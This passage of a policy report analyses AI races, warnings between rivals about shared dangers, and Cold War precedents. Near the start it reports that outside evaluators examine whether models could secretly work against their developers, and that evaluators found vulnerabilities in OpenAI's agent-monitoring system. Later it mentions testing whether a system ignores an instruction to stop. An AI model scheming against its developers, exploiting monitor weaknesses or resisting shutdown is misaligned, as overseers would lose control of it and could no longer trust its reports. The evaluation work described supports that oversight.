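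OpenAI's arrangements had a more difficult start. Within weeks of the pledge, it fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was still committed to embedding assessors. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but if employees fear that talking to evaluators could get them fired, the evaluators will learn less.

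On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main terms:

| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and error |
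| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how these cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

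thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the agreements fell well short of what Altman had promised. The projects are short, the evaluators have no access to the company's internal messaging system, and they can speak only to certain people. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's project was narrower than the one METR had proposed. The three former employees also saw the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. thezvi allowed that OpenAI might be keeping its White House commitment, which was weaker, and might widen access later.

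Close access seems to uncover problems. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities.

The evaluators are there to assess danger and misconduct, not to confirm that a company has stopped, so whether their work could help to stop a race is a separate question. Confirming a halt may well be easier than assessing danger. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to make sure test results reflect how a model behaves outside the test. An evaluator with an employee's access could more easily find out whether a company was still training a new model, and could announce the answer without revealing how the model worked.

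An answer on whether a company had stopped would also have to come quickly. METR published its reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. A simple notice that a company had stopped or restarted should take much less time than such a review, but neither company has promised to provide that notice. Every company that signed the White House document is American. If one of them stopped, evaluators could help it prove this to its Chinese rivals, but it would have no comparable way to learn whether they had stopped too.

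## Why an actor might warn its rival of a shared danger

An inspector can confirm that a rival has stopped, but a rival that sees no danger has little reason to stop. Two governments can disagree about how likely the same technology is to cause a shared disaster. The more worried government may then want its rival to understand the technology better, or at least what could go wrong with it.

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, made a similar argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. He was writing for American military and intelligence officials, and he accepted that the armed forces should try to stay ahead of every potential enemy, but he argued that being ahead would not make them safe.

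### Superiority is not security

Danzig expects complex and poorly understood technologies to produce accidents, sabotage and unintended effects. He bases this on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems, and applies it to AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), which draws on an interview with him, gives examples. The United States once accidentally dropped two nuclear bombs on North Carolina, though neither detonated. A nuclear test at Bikini Atoll was more powerful than expected and exposed more than 600 people to fallout. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery's computer misidentified a British jet as an enemy, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew members.

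The rest of the argument has four steps:

1. Superiority helps to deter attacks, but deterrence works by changing what an enemy decides to do. Nobody decides to have an accident, so deterrence does not prevent them.
2. New technology spreads, usually soon after someone invents it.
3. Some of the countries that acquire it will probably have lower safety standards than the United States, and less money to spend on meeting them.
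4. Their accidents can harm Americans too. Danzig's examples are pathogens, AI systems, computer viruses and radiation.

The pursuit of superiority therefore tends to increase the danger of losing control, and a lead over other countries gives no protection from their mistakes. Danzig concludes that the United States has to help its opponents keep control of what they build. He proposes that it pursue these measures with them:

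- agreed systems for reporting accidents
- shared controls
- common contingency plans
- norms and treaties

At home, he wants the military to shift some effort from preparing for deliberate attacks to planning for accidents. He also wants engineers to design systems that fail less harmfully and recover more easily, before the armed forces depend on them. He expects little from the usual safeguard of keeping a human "in the loop". As Breaking Defense explains, operators who get all their information from a machine can't independently check what it does.

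Danzig applied similar reasoning to nuclear weapons in an earlier report. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology*, he recommended talking to Russia and China about how insecure computers could undermine nuclear command and attack warning. After *Technology Roulette* came out, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $400,352 to help him take the report's ideas to American officials and to national security leaders abroad.

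The third step is the easiest to dispute, because officials in other countries may think their own standards are higher. As in the replaceability argument, two rivals can each believe the other is the dangerous one. But the conclusion doesn't depend on American standards being better. A rival as careful as the United States will also have accidents, and if those accidents can spread, the United States has an interest in preventing them.

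A bigger difficulty is that, according to Danzig, nobody can reliably estimate the risks. If he is right, a government that takes his advice has to persuade a suspicious rival of a danger that the government itself can't reliably estimate.

### When only one side sees the danger

The payoffs from the beginning of the report show what a successful warning could achieve. A shared disaster, which has probability *r* if anyone goes ahead, reduces every payoff to 0. Suppose the actor puts *r* at 40 per cent and its rival puts it at 10 per cent. Each expects these payoffs for itself:

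| | Actor (*r* = 40%) | Rival (*r* = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It goes ahead alone | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both go ahead | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the actor expected its rival to hold back, it would hold back too, since it would get 3 by doing so and 2.4 by going ahead. But the rival does better by going ahead whatever the actor does. If the actor knows this, its best choice is to go ahead too and get 0.6. Because its rival disagrees about the danger, the actor joins a race that it thinks has a 40 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

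The actor could instead try to raise its rival's estimate of *r*. Raising it from 10 to 20 per cent would achieve nothing, because going ahead alone would still be worth 3.2 to the rival, more than mutual restraint. Above 25 per cent, the rival prefers mutual restraint, and both actors are in an assurance game. But a warning that only just succeeds achieves very little, because a rival that puts *r* at 26 per cent has to be 95 per cent sure that the actor will hold back before it will do the same.

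Each side must also know that the warning has worked. Suppose the rival now puts *r* at 30 per cent, but the actor doesn't know this. The actor still expects the rival to go ahead, so it goes ahead itself. The rival foresees this and goes ahead too, although both would prefer to stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) observes that self-preservation can lead to cooperation when each side understands the danger. In this example, each side must also know that the other understands it, so it helps more if the rival admits the danger publicly than if it only changes its mind privately.

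An honest exchange of evidence could also make the actor less worried. If the two compared what they knew and settled on 25 per cent, halfway between their estimates, neither would hold back unless it was completely certain that the other would too. The actor should be ready for this, because its rival may have good reasons for a lower estimate.

#### Fear of losing

Some rivals might believe the warning and go ahead anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The payoffs above reflect this attitude, since being left behind is worth 0, the same as a disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentives in a race into impatience, the harm a racer's risk does to others, and the contest itself. Better information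 about the danger doesn't remove any of these.

The actor can improve its chances by making defeat less frightening to the rival. Suppose the actor credibly offers to share the benefits of the technology, so that being left behind is worth 2 if there is no disaster. Suppose also that the rival puts *r* at 30 per cent. If the actor goes ahead, holding back is worth 1.4 to the rival and going ahead is worth 0.7. If the actor holds back, the values are 3 and 2.8. Holding back is therefore the rival's best choice whatever the actor does, and the rival no longer needs to trust the actor to hold back too. The offer would not be enough by itself, because a rival that still put *r* at 10 per cent would get 3.6 by overtaking an actor that held back, compared with 3 by also holding back.

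### Whether a warning looks like a trick

A rival has good reason to suspect a warning. In the example, an actor that sincerely puts *r* at 40 per cent gains 2.4 if its warning leads to mutual restraint. An actor that secretly agrees with its rival's 10 per cent would gain 2.7 if the rival held back, because it could go ahead alone and get 3.6 instead of 0.9. Both would send the warning, so the rival learns nothing from it. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that messages with no direct effect on payoffs convey less as the interests of speaker and listener move apart.

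The rival can't tell from the actor's behaviour whether the warning is sincere, because even a sincere actor will keep developing the dangerous technology until it believes that its rival will stop.

In a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig said that AI gives a large but temporary advantage to whoever first uses it to attack and defend software. A country with that advantage could secure its own systems and plant hidden weaknesses in its opponents' software to deter them from attacking. This is consistent with his view of accidents, since a country can want to win a contest and also want nobody to lose control. But a Chinese official who knew both arguments might wonder which one prompted an American warning.

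The best reply to this objection is to give the rival evidence it can check for itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the technology has a fatal flaw. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a finding that is three times as likely if the flaw exists as if it doesn't raises that chance to 25 per cent. A finding that is six times as likely raises it to 40 per cent.

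Suppose that a test detects the flaw 80 per cent of the time when it exists and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If the rival runs the test and gets a positive result, its estimate should rise to 47 per cent, which is enough to change the game. If the actor only tells the rival that the result was positive, and the rival thinks the actor is 50 per cent likely to invent a positive result when the test finds nothing, its estimate should rise to just 15 per cent, which is too low to change the game.

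A rival can check arguments too, especially if they start from something it already believes. Katzke and Futerman apply Danzig's idea of technology roulette to superintelligence in this way. They suppose that states would race to build it because it would give them a decisive military advantage. But a system that could defeat national militaries would be far more dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and the fast development that such an advantage implies would leave little time to devise new methods of control. They take no position on how likely loss of control is. A government can follow this reasoning without trusting its rival, although it might reject the premise about speed.

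A rival may believe a warning and still not change what it does. In the simulated AI race, players made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reviews earlier experiments on contests, which found that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes more of the prize. A rival that is far behind may therefore be the hardest to influence with a warning, even if it is also the most likely to have an accident.

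### Whether it advertises the weapon

Warning a rival that a technology is dangerous also reveals that it may work. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term "information hazard", pointed out that drawing attention to a dangerous idea can increase the risk even if the idea is already public. For example, a government that warns of a new way to make a pathogen may lead a weapons programme to try it.

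Whether to speak depends partly on what the rival is already doing. These figures are again invented. If the rival has already started, a warning lowers the chance that it finishes from 90 to 50 per cent. If it hasn't, the warning arouses its interest and raises that chance from 5 to 20 per cent. With *x* as the probability that it has already started, a warning makes the technology less likely to appear when

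0.4*x* > 0.15(1 − *x*),

or when *x* is above about 27 per cent. An actor that is fairly sure its rival has never thought of the technology should keep quiet. One that thinks the rival has probably begun has little left to hide.

Silence can give things away as well. Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing.

The arithmetic understates how much the kind of harm matters. A state looking for weapons will see a pathogen it can aim at an enemy as an opportunity, but it will find one that would also kill its own people much less attractive. A warning of a shared disaster describes the second kind of danger. Such a warning can also usually leave out instructions for causing the harm. For example, an actor can explain that a class of AI systems tends to escape its operators' control without explaining how to build one.

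Danzig's report reproduces a checklist that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, has used before starting a programme. Officials ask how long a major competitor would need to weaponise the technology after learning of it, and whether they would regret having developed it if someone stole or copied it. They also ask whether they can develop defences first, and how foreign intelligence services might misinterpret the programme. An actor could ask the same questions before warning a rival. If a defence is nearly ready, for instance, it may be worth delaying the warning until the defence is finished.

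### Whether safety help makes recklessness cheaper

Danzig wants to help opponents avoid accidents as well as warn them, but a safer technology may tempt its owners to hurry. Robert Trager and his co-authors have studied the trade-off between safety and performance in several models. An extension of the Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model shows when help could backfire.

Take two equally capable states with an enmity of 1 and a decisiveness of 4. Without help, each chooses a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Now suppose both receive a technique that prevents a share *h* of the disasters that would otherwise happen, however careless its user is. A state that chooses a safety of *s* then has a safe project with probability

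*S* = 1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *s*).

If a state cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε, as it did without the help. Winning is worth *S* more than losing, so the gain is ε*S*. The cut makes the state's own project less safe by (1 − *h*)ε, which matters in the half of races that it wins, so the loss is ε(1 − *h*)/2. The states stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at

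*S* = (1 − *h*)/2.

As the help improves, the chance of a safe outcome falls until *h* reaches one-third, when the states have no safety left to cut.

| Share of disasters the help prevents | Safety each state chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.39 | 55% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 33% | 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 0 | 20% |

Help makes this race more dangerous if it prevents less than half of all disasters, and safer if it prevents more than half. The states overreact because the help makes cutting corners less risky and also makes winning worth more, since the winner is more likely to survive.

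If only the rival gets a technique that prevents 20 per cent of disasters, the total risk rises to about 54 per cent. The rival's chance of winning also rises to 58 per cent, because it can be less careful. The actor that gave the help is worse off in both respects.

Help that lets states take the same precautions with less delay has the opposite effect. Suppose a shared tool means that each unit of safety reduces speed by *k* units instead of one. Cutting safety by ε then raises the chance of winning by only *k*ε, and the states settle on a safety of 1/(2*k*). If *k* is 0.8, they choose 0.625 and the risk falls to 37.5 per cent. If *k* is 0.5, they choose full safety.

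Help is therefore more reliable when it makes precautions easier to take than when it limits the harm from carelessness. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that research on controlling AI uses computing power that could have sped up development, and that thorough human review slows development considerably. A test that takes an hour instead of a month, or a monitoring tool that needs few computers, would leave more time or computing power for development. An emergency shutdown device that protects even a careless laboratory is more likely to have the perverse effect, unless it works very well.

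The calculation is unfavorable to safety help because it assumes hostile, evenly matched states that respond exactly as the model predicts. It also counts only the risk from the winner's project. If the loser's experiments can also cause a shared disaster, as in Danzig's examples, the help does some further good by making them safer. But an actor deciding what to give its rival should at least consider that the rival might respond by saving time or taking more chances.

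### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Danzig warns that accidents will happen, but he doesn't say which system will cause one or how far development can safely go. Experiments on climate negotiations, several of them run by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, suggest that such vagueness can be a serious weakness. In these experiments, each member of a group decides how much of their own money to spend on cutting imaginary emissions. If the group does too little and crosses a dangerous threshold, everyone suffers a large loss.

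*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups can coordinate well enough to stay on the safe side of a threshold when they know exactly where it is. When they don't know, coordination collapses and catastrophe is almost guaranteed.

A simple version with invented numbers shows why. Ten players have 20 chips each, and a player loses 1 for each chip they contribute. If the group contributes fewer than 100 chips, a disaster occurs and every player loses 30. Suppose everyone plans to give ten. A player who gives nothing instead saves 10 but causes the disaster and loses 30, so nobody wants to cheat. This is an assurance game because everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, since one player's 20 chips can't reach the threshold alone.

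Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 50 and 150 chips, with every value equally likely. Each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, which is worth 0.3 to the player who gives it. The chip costs that player 1, so each player would rather keep it. It is worth 3 to the group, but 2.7 of that goes to the other nine players. The uncertainty has turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. All ten players keep their chips and lose 30 each, when they could have given 15 each and been completely safe.

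If better science narrowed the range to between 90 and 110, an extra chip would lower the chance of disaster by 5 points and be worth 1.5 to its owner. Giving 11 chips each would then be an equilibrium, and no disaster would follow. In this example, the change comes when the range becomes narrower than 30 chips, so a small gain in knowledge may achieve nothing until a further gain brings the range below that width.

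Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be does much less harm. If the loss could be anywhere from 15 to 45, with an average of 30, players who care only about the average loss would act as if they knew it would be 30.

In a technology race, the chips would be progress that each actor gives up, and the threshold would be the point beyond which the technology becomes uncontrollable. Telling a rival roughly where this point lies, for example by naming an ability that makes an AI system unsafe to train further, should do more to prevent a race than describing again how terrible the disaster would be. Describing the disaster could still help if it is far worse than people had supposed. When the threshold could be anywhere between 50 and 150, players would contribute if they stood to lose more than 100, so people who believe that AI could kill everyone might hold back even if they don't know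 exactly where the danger begins.

The laboratory groups were trying to avoid a shared loss, and no member gained by getting ahead of the others. Rivals in a race do gain that way, so coordination is probably harder for them. Even a vague warning may help, though, because groups with an uncertain threshold still cooperated more than groups with no threshold at all.

### What is safest to share

Given these objections, it seems better to share tools that make caution easier, and evidence that the rival can check but that doesn't explain how to build a weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four ways in which joint research on AI safety could go wrong. It could advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage.

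Some safety research has already advanced AI generally. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models safer and also more capable. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of work:

| Area | Example | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training project used | Inspectors could learn about hardware and security systems, and a hidden flaw could let a rival fake compliance |
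| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States could steer standards to their own advantage |
| Infrastructure | Shared software or computers for safety research | A rival could use them to build more capable AI, or tamper with them |
| Evaluations | Tests of what an AI system can do | Methods that bring out a system's full ability could also improve the rival's systems |

They judged verification and protocols to be easier for rivals to cooperate on, though they did not rule out the other two areas. Protocols are mostly a record of what everyone already knows, so they reveal few secrets. Verification research can often focus on confirming claims without uncovering anything new about a system. Rivals could make it harder to plant a hidden flaw by developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find weaknesses.

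Bucknall and colleagues assessed the risks of cooperation but left its specific benefits to later work. That gap matters here because the safest topics may not be the most persuasive. A protocol that contains only common knowledge is unlikely to raise a rival's estimate of the chance of disaster from 10 per cent to 40. The evidence most likely to do so is a test in which a system does something dangerous, but evaluations are a riskier area for cooperation. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" could greatly improve its answers, which shows how a way of testing a model can become a way of improving it. A test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress.

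An actor can limit what it reveals by choosing what to test. Showing that a system can attack computer networks may reveal how to carry out such an attack. It would reveal much less to show that the system ignores an instruction to stop, which is also closer to the danger both sides share. The actor could also give its rival the testing software so that the rival can examine its own models in private. The UK's AI Safety Institute and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation have built general evaluation software, and Bucknall and colleagues think that high-level tools like these probably don't expose sensitive national information.

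Reports of accidents come close to what Danzig proposed in 2018. Governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to report, and who should be told. Existing databases rely on news articles, so they miss accidents that never become public, and a rival might learn most from those. A report can describe what went wrong without explaining how the system works, but the rival can check it only if it includes enough detail to reproduce the failure.

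Joint scientific reviews are better suited to helping each side learn what the other believes. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, contributed to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* in May 2024. When rivals put their names to the same assessment, each can see that the other has at least publicly acknowledged the danger. Bucknall and colleagues warn that political pressure could distort such reviews, and a text that every government can accept may be too cautious to change anyone's mind.

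They also suggest common standards for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Countries could agree on general methods and keep their own security arrangements secret, as they already do with encryption standards. The standards would make it harder for terrorists or careless imitators to steal a dangerous system, and theft is one of the ways Danzig expects technology to spread. They would also make it harder for the rivals to steal from each other, so a government that relies on spying to keep up would lose some of its ability to do so.

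## What happened when rivals discussed shared dangers

Past cases give only limited evidence about whether such warnings work. A rival may change course after a warning for its own reasons, or carry on because it has already gone too far to stop. In the first important case of the nuclear age, the rival never received the warning.

### Bohr's appeal in 1944

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became an adviser to the Allied bomb project. He expected the bomb to start an arms race with the Soviet Union unless the Allies agreed beforehand on some way to control it. He proposed that Roosevelt and Churchill tell Stalin that the project existed, but not how to build a bomb. He wanted them to do this while the bomb was unfinished and the three countries were still fighting Germany together.

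Bohr met Churchill in May 1944, and the conversation went badly. Roosevelt was friendlier in August and left Bohr thinking that they agreed. But in September the two leaders signed a secret memorandum at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, rejecting the suggestion that they tell the world about the atomic bomb project as a step towards international control. They also called for steps to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

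The Russians already knew about the bomb project. Soviet agents had been sending Moscow documents from the British project since 1941, the Soviet Union had set up its own bomb laboratory in 1943, and by September 1944 the physicist Klaus Fuchs was spying inside Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. The secrecy that Churchill was defending therefore mostly kept the news from everyone else. In the invented example in the last section, a warning was worth giving if the rival was more than about 27 per cent likely to have started, and the Soviet Union had certainly started.

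American officials considered something close to Bohr's idea once more before the bomb was ready. In May 1945 General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested inviting two Soviet scientists to watch the first test. James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, objected that Stalin would then ask to become a partner in the project. At the Potsdam conference in July, President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not mention atomic energy or propose any control over it. After Hiroshima, Stalin gave the Soviet bomb project the highest priority, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

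Bohr's advice might not have prevented the race. Stalin had known about the Allied project for years, so an announcement would have told him only that his allies were willing to be open with him. He might still have thought they meant to keep the weapon for themselves. The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Allies told him.

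Bohr's argument about timing is more convincing. In June 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, offering to give up its bombs once a system of inspection was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned before inspections began, and the talks failed. In 1944 neither side had a bomb to give up, so they could have discussed inspection without first settling who would disarm. An early approach would probably not have stopped the Soviet project, but it would have avoided one of the obstacles that defeated the Baruch Plan.

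### Locks for other countries' weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons stationed in Europe. The United States also stood to benefit from locks on Soviet weapons, since a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would do as much damage as one launched on Moscow's orders.

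Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) examines American decisions about sharing this kind of technology. American officials shared the idea of a lock with the Soviet Union, but not the design. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Defense Department lawyer, gave a public speech in Michigan describing how the United States guarded against accidental and unauthorised use. The speech revealed little that would help anyone build a weapon or defeat an American lock.

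The Soviet Union later developed its own locks, but it is hard to know how much the American example influenced this. Soviet leaders had never trusted their generals with much independence, and for years they kept many warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. The Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 gave them another reason to tighten control. A government with these worries might well have thought of locks without American help. At most, the American disclosure probably led the Soviets to the idea sooner and showed them that a nuclear power could lock its weapons and still rely on them.

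The two countries wrote some of this into an agreement in September 1971. Each promised to maintain and improve its precautions against accidental or unauthorised use, and to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. They already had a direct line between their capitals, set up in 1963 after the missile crisis.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States gave Russia far more practical help. American and Russian weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories, and the United States paid for better protection of warheads and nuclear material. Russia was then much less of a rival, and it badly needed money. Both countries also feared that someone would steal a weapon, and neither could gain from such a theft.

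The United States gave China and Pakistan less help. Chinese weapons scientists were interested in American locks in the 1990s, but the United States did not supply any. Visits between American and Chinese laboratories ended late that decade amid accusations that China had stolen American weapon designs. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent nearly $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal, including with equipment and training, but did not share its own locks. American lawyers worried that doing so could violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Pakistan does not count as a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch allowing Washington to disable their weapons.

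Ding's explanation is partly about the technology itself. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but a modern lock is part of the weapon's design, so specialists from both countries may have to work together for some time before the receiving side can use it, which requires mutual trust. This helps explain why the United States could influence the Soviet Union in 1962, at the height of the Cold War, but found it difficult to help China 30 years later, when relations were much better. Politics and law also played a part, and there are too few cases to separate these factors cleanly from the technology.

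The lock is also an awkward example of safety help, because it may make a government more willing to keep its weapons ready for use. A country that stores warheads separately from missiles has a crude but effective protection against unauthorised use. With reliable locks, it might feel safe enough to mount the warheads on the missiles and send them to units in the field. Some American officials and analysts worried about this in Pakistan's case. The same problem appeared in the previous section's arithmetic for devices that limit the harm from carelessness.

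### Missile defence

By the mid-1960s both superpowers were working on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), meant to shoot down incoming warheads. Many American scientists had come to think these would make both sides less safe. If one side built defences, the other would overwhelm them by adding more missiles, which cost less than the defences. Both sides would have spent a great deal of money, and a war would be at least as destructive as before.

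The scientists thought that a defensive system would make the rival much more likely to expand its offensive forces, while the usual Soviet view was that a purely defensive system threatened nobody.

American scientists argued for restraint in missile defence to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West met as private individuals, and in a smaller Soviet–American study group. In early 1964, for example, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper making this argument at the Pugwash conference in India. The Soviet participants were unconvinced at first, but over the next few years some of them began to make the same argument at home.

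Robert McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet leadership directly in June 1967, when President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara explained that the United States would respond to Soviet defences by building more offensive missiles. Kosygin rejected this angrily, replying, as McNamara remembered it, that defence was moral and offence was immoral. The timing was poor, since Israel had defeated two Soviet allies earlier that month and the United States was bombing a third, North Vietnam. Kosygin's colleagues may also not have authorised him to agree to anything.

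McNamara then weakened his own case. In the September 1967 speech quoted earlier, where he defended planning for the worst plausible case, he repeated his argument against large missile defences but announced that the United States would build a small one to defend against China.

In June 1968 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said his government was ready to discuss limits on offensive and defensive weapons. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until November 1969. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptors apiece. They cut this to one site each in 1974. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

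#### Whether the scientists changed Soviet minds

Two political scientists give much of the credit to the experts. Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, describes how a group of American specialists developed the theory of arms control, persuaded their own government to adopt it, and helped spread it to the Soviet Union. Matthew Evangelista (1999), in *Unarmed Forces*, traces contacts between Soviet and Western scientists in more detail and argues that they influenced Soviet policy on missile defence.

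There are at least three other explanations, and the first is cost. The system the Soviet Union was building around Moscow was expensive and unlikely to stop a large attack, and the government installed only about half of the interceptors it had planned. A government that had lost faith in its own system would give up little by agreeing to limit everyone's.

The second is parity. In 1967 the Soviet Union still had fewer long-range missiles than the United States, and a treaty would have meant accepting a smaller force. The Soviet Union caught up in land-based missiles around 1969 or 1970, so by 1972 it could accept limits without appearing weaker.

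The third explanation is American pressure. Gromyko made his announcement three days after the US Senate voted to fund the new missile defence system. The Soviet Union had good reason to fear competing in radars and computers, where the Americans were ahead. On this view, the Soviet leaders only needed to be convinced that American defences would be better than theirs, not that defences were destabilising in general.

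Cost, parity and pressure explain the timing better than the scientists' argument does. That argument had been circulating in Moscow since at least 1964, but the Soviet position changed in 1968, as the missile gap was closing and the Senate was voting. Those three factors explain the treaty's form less well. A government that thinks defence is harmless but too expensive can cancel its own system without a treaty. One that fears American technology might well demand limits on American offensive weapons as well as defences, as Kosygin did. A permanent treaty that deliberately left both populations exposed to attack makes more sense if the Soviet government had at least partly accepted that defences encourage more missiles.

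The example of the physicist Andrei Sakharov makes it less certain that the scientific meetings mattered. Sakharov, who worked on nuclear weapons in a closed city and did not attend Pugwash conferences, wrote to the Soviet leadership in July 1967 urging it to accept an American proposal for limits on missile defence. If he could reach this conclusion from his own knowledge of the weapons, perhaps others could too, though he would have known of the American proposal. People who took part in the meetings have also had a natural reason to remember them as important.

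The experts probably gave Soviet leaders an argument to use once they had other reasons to want an agreement. That was still useful, and it suggests that a warning can fail at first but help several years later. It also suggests that Kosygin's outburst was weak evidence of what his government would eventually do.

The ABM Treaty restrained only one part of the race, and both countries continued to add warheads to their missiles throughout the 1970s. Compliance with the treaty was also easier to check than it would be for all but a few dangerous technologies. Missile defences needed large radars that were difficult to hide, so both sides could monitor them by satellite and neither had to let in inspectors.

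### Information that may have encouraged a rival

The objection that a warning can advertise a weapon has some history behind it, though the evidence is thinner than the stories suggest.

In the 1960s American intelligence used an army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, to feed Soviet intelligence false information about nerve agent research. Cassidy pretended to be a spy and passed his Soviet contacts a mixture of real and invented material, meant to persuade the Soviet Union to waste money on work that American scientists had found to be a dead end. In *Cassidy's Run* (2000), the journalist David Wise raised the possibility that the plan backfired. Soviet chemists, believing that the Americans had succeeded, may have worked harder and developed weapons they would not otherwise have had.

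Nobody has shown that Cassidy's reports led the Soviet Union to expand its chemical weapons research. The Soviets had a large programme long before Cassidy, built partly on what they captured from Germany in 1945, and they had plenty of reasons to continue it. Proving the connection would require Soviet documents showing that officials expanded a particular line of research because of his reports. Wise offers a plausible sequence of events and the opinions of people who knew one side of it.

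Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, wrote in 2000 that American deception operations had also suggested to the Soviet Union that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. If Soviet officials believed this after 1969, the United States had helped to create the suspicion that Ken Alibek and his colleagues later described. Such deception would have been the opposite of warning a rival about a shared danger, because it implied that the weapon was worth having and that the United States could not be trusted to give it up. But Soviet officials could have reached the same conclusion without being deceived, by assuming that the United States would act as they did.

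The evidence about al-Qaeda is more direct. In late 2001 a Wall Street Journal reporter bought a computer in Kabul that members of the group had used. It contained an April 1999 memo about chemical and biological weapons by Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader. He wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only when its enemies drew attention to them by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make.

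The participant gave his reason in a private document soon after the events, with no obvious motive to flatter Western officials. The memorandum is therefore good evidence that public alarm affected at least one senior figure, but weaker evidence that the warnings caused the project. Another group, Aum Shinrikyo, had released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, and the attack would have received enormous publicity regardless of what Western officials said. Al-Qaeda had also reportedly tried to buy uranium in the early 1990s, so its interest in weapons of mass destruction predated the memorandum. The group is not known to have produced a usable biological weapon before the American invasion of Afghanistan disrupted its work.

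Neither case involved a warning of a shared disaster. Cassidy's handlers wanted the Soviet Union to think that a weapon worked, and Western officials told the public that a weapon was easy to make and would frighten people, both of which appeal to terrorists. These examples are a good reason to be careful about describing how accessible a weapon is, but they are much weaker evidence about the kind of warning Danzig had in mind.

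### The United States and China on AI

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Each side described how it saw the risks, but they issued no joint statement. The Americans also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their technology.

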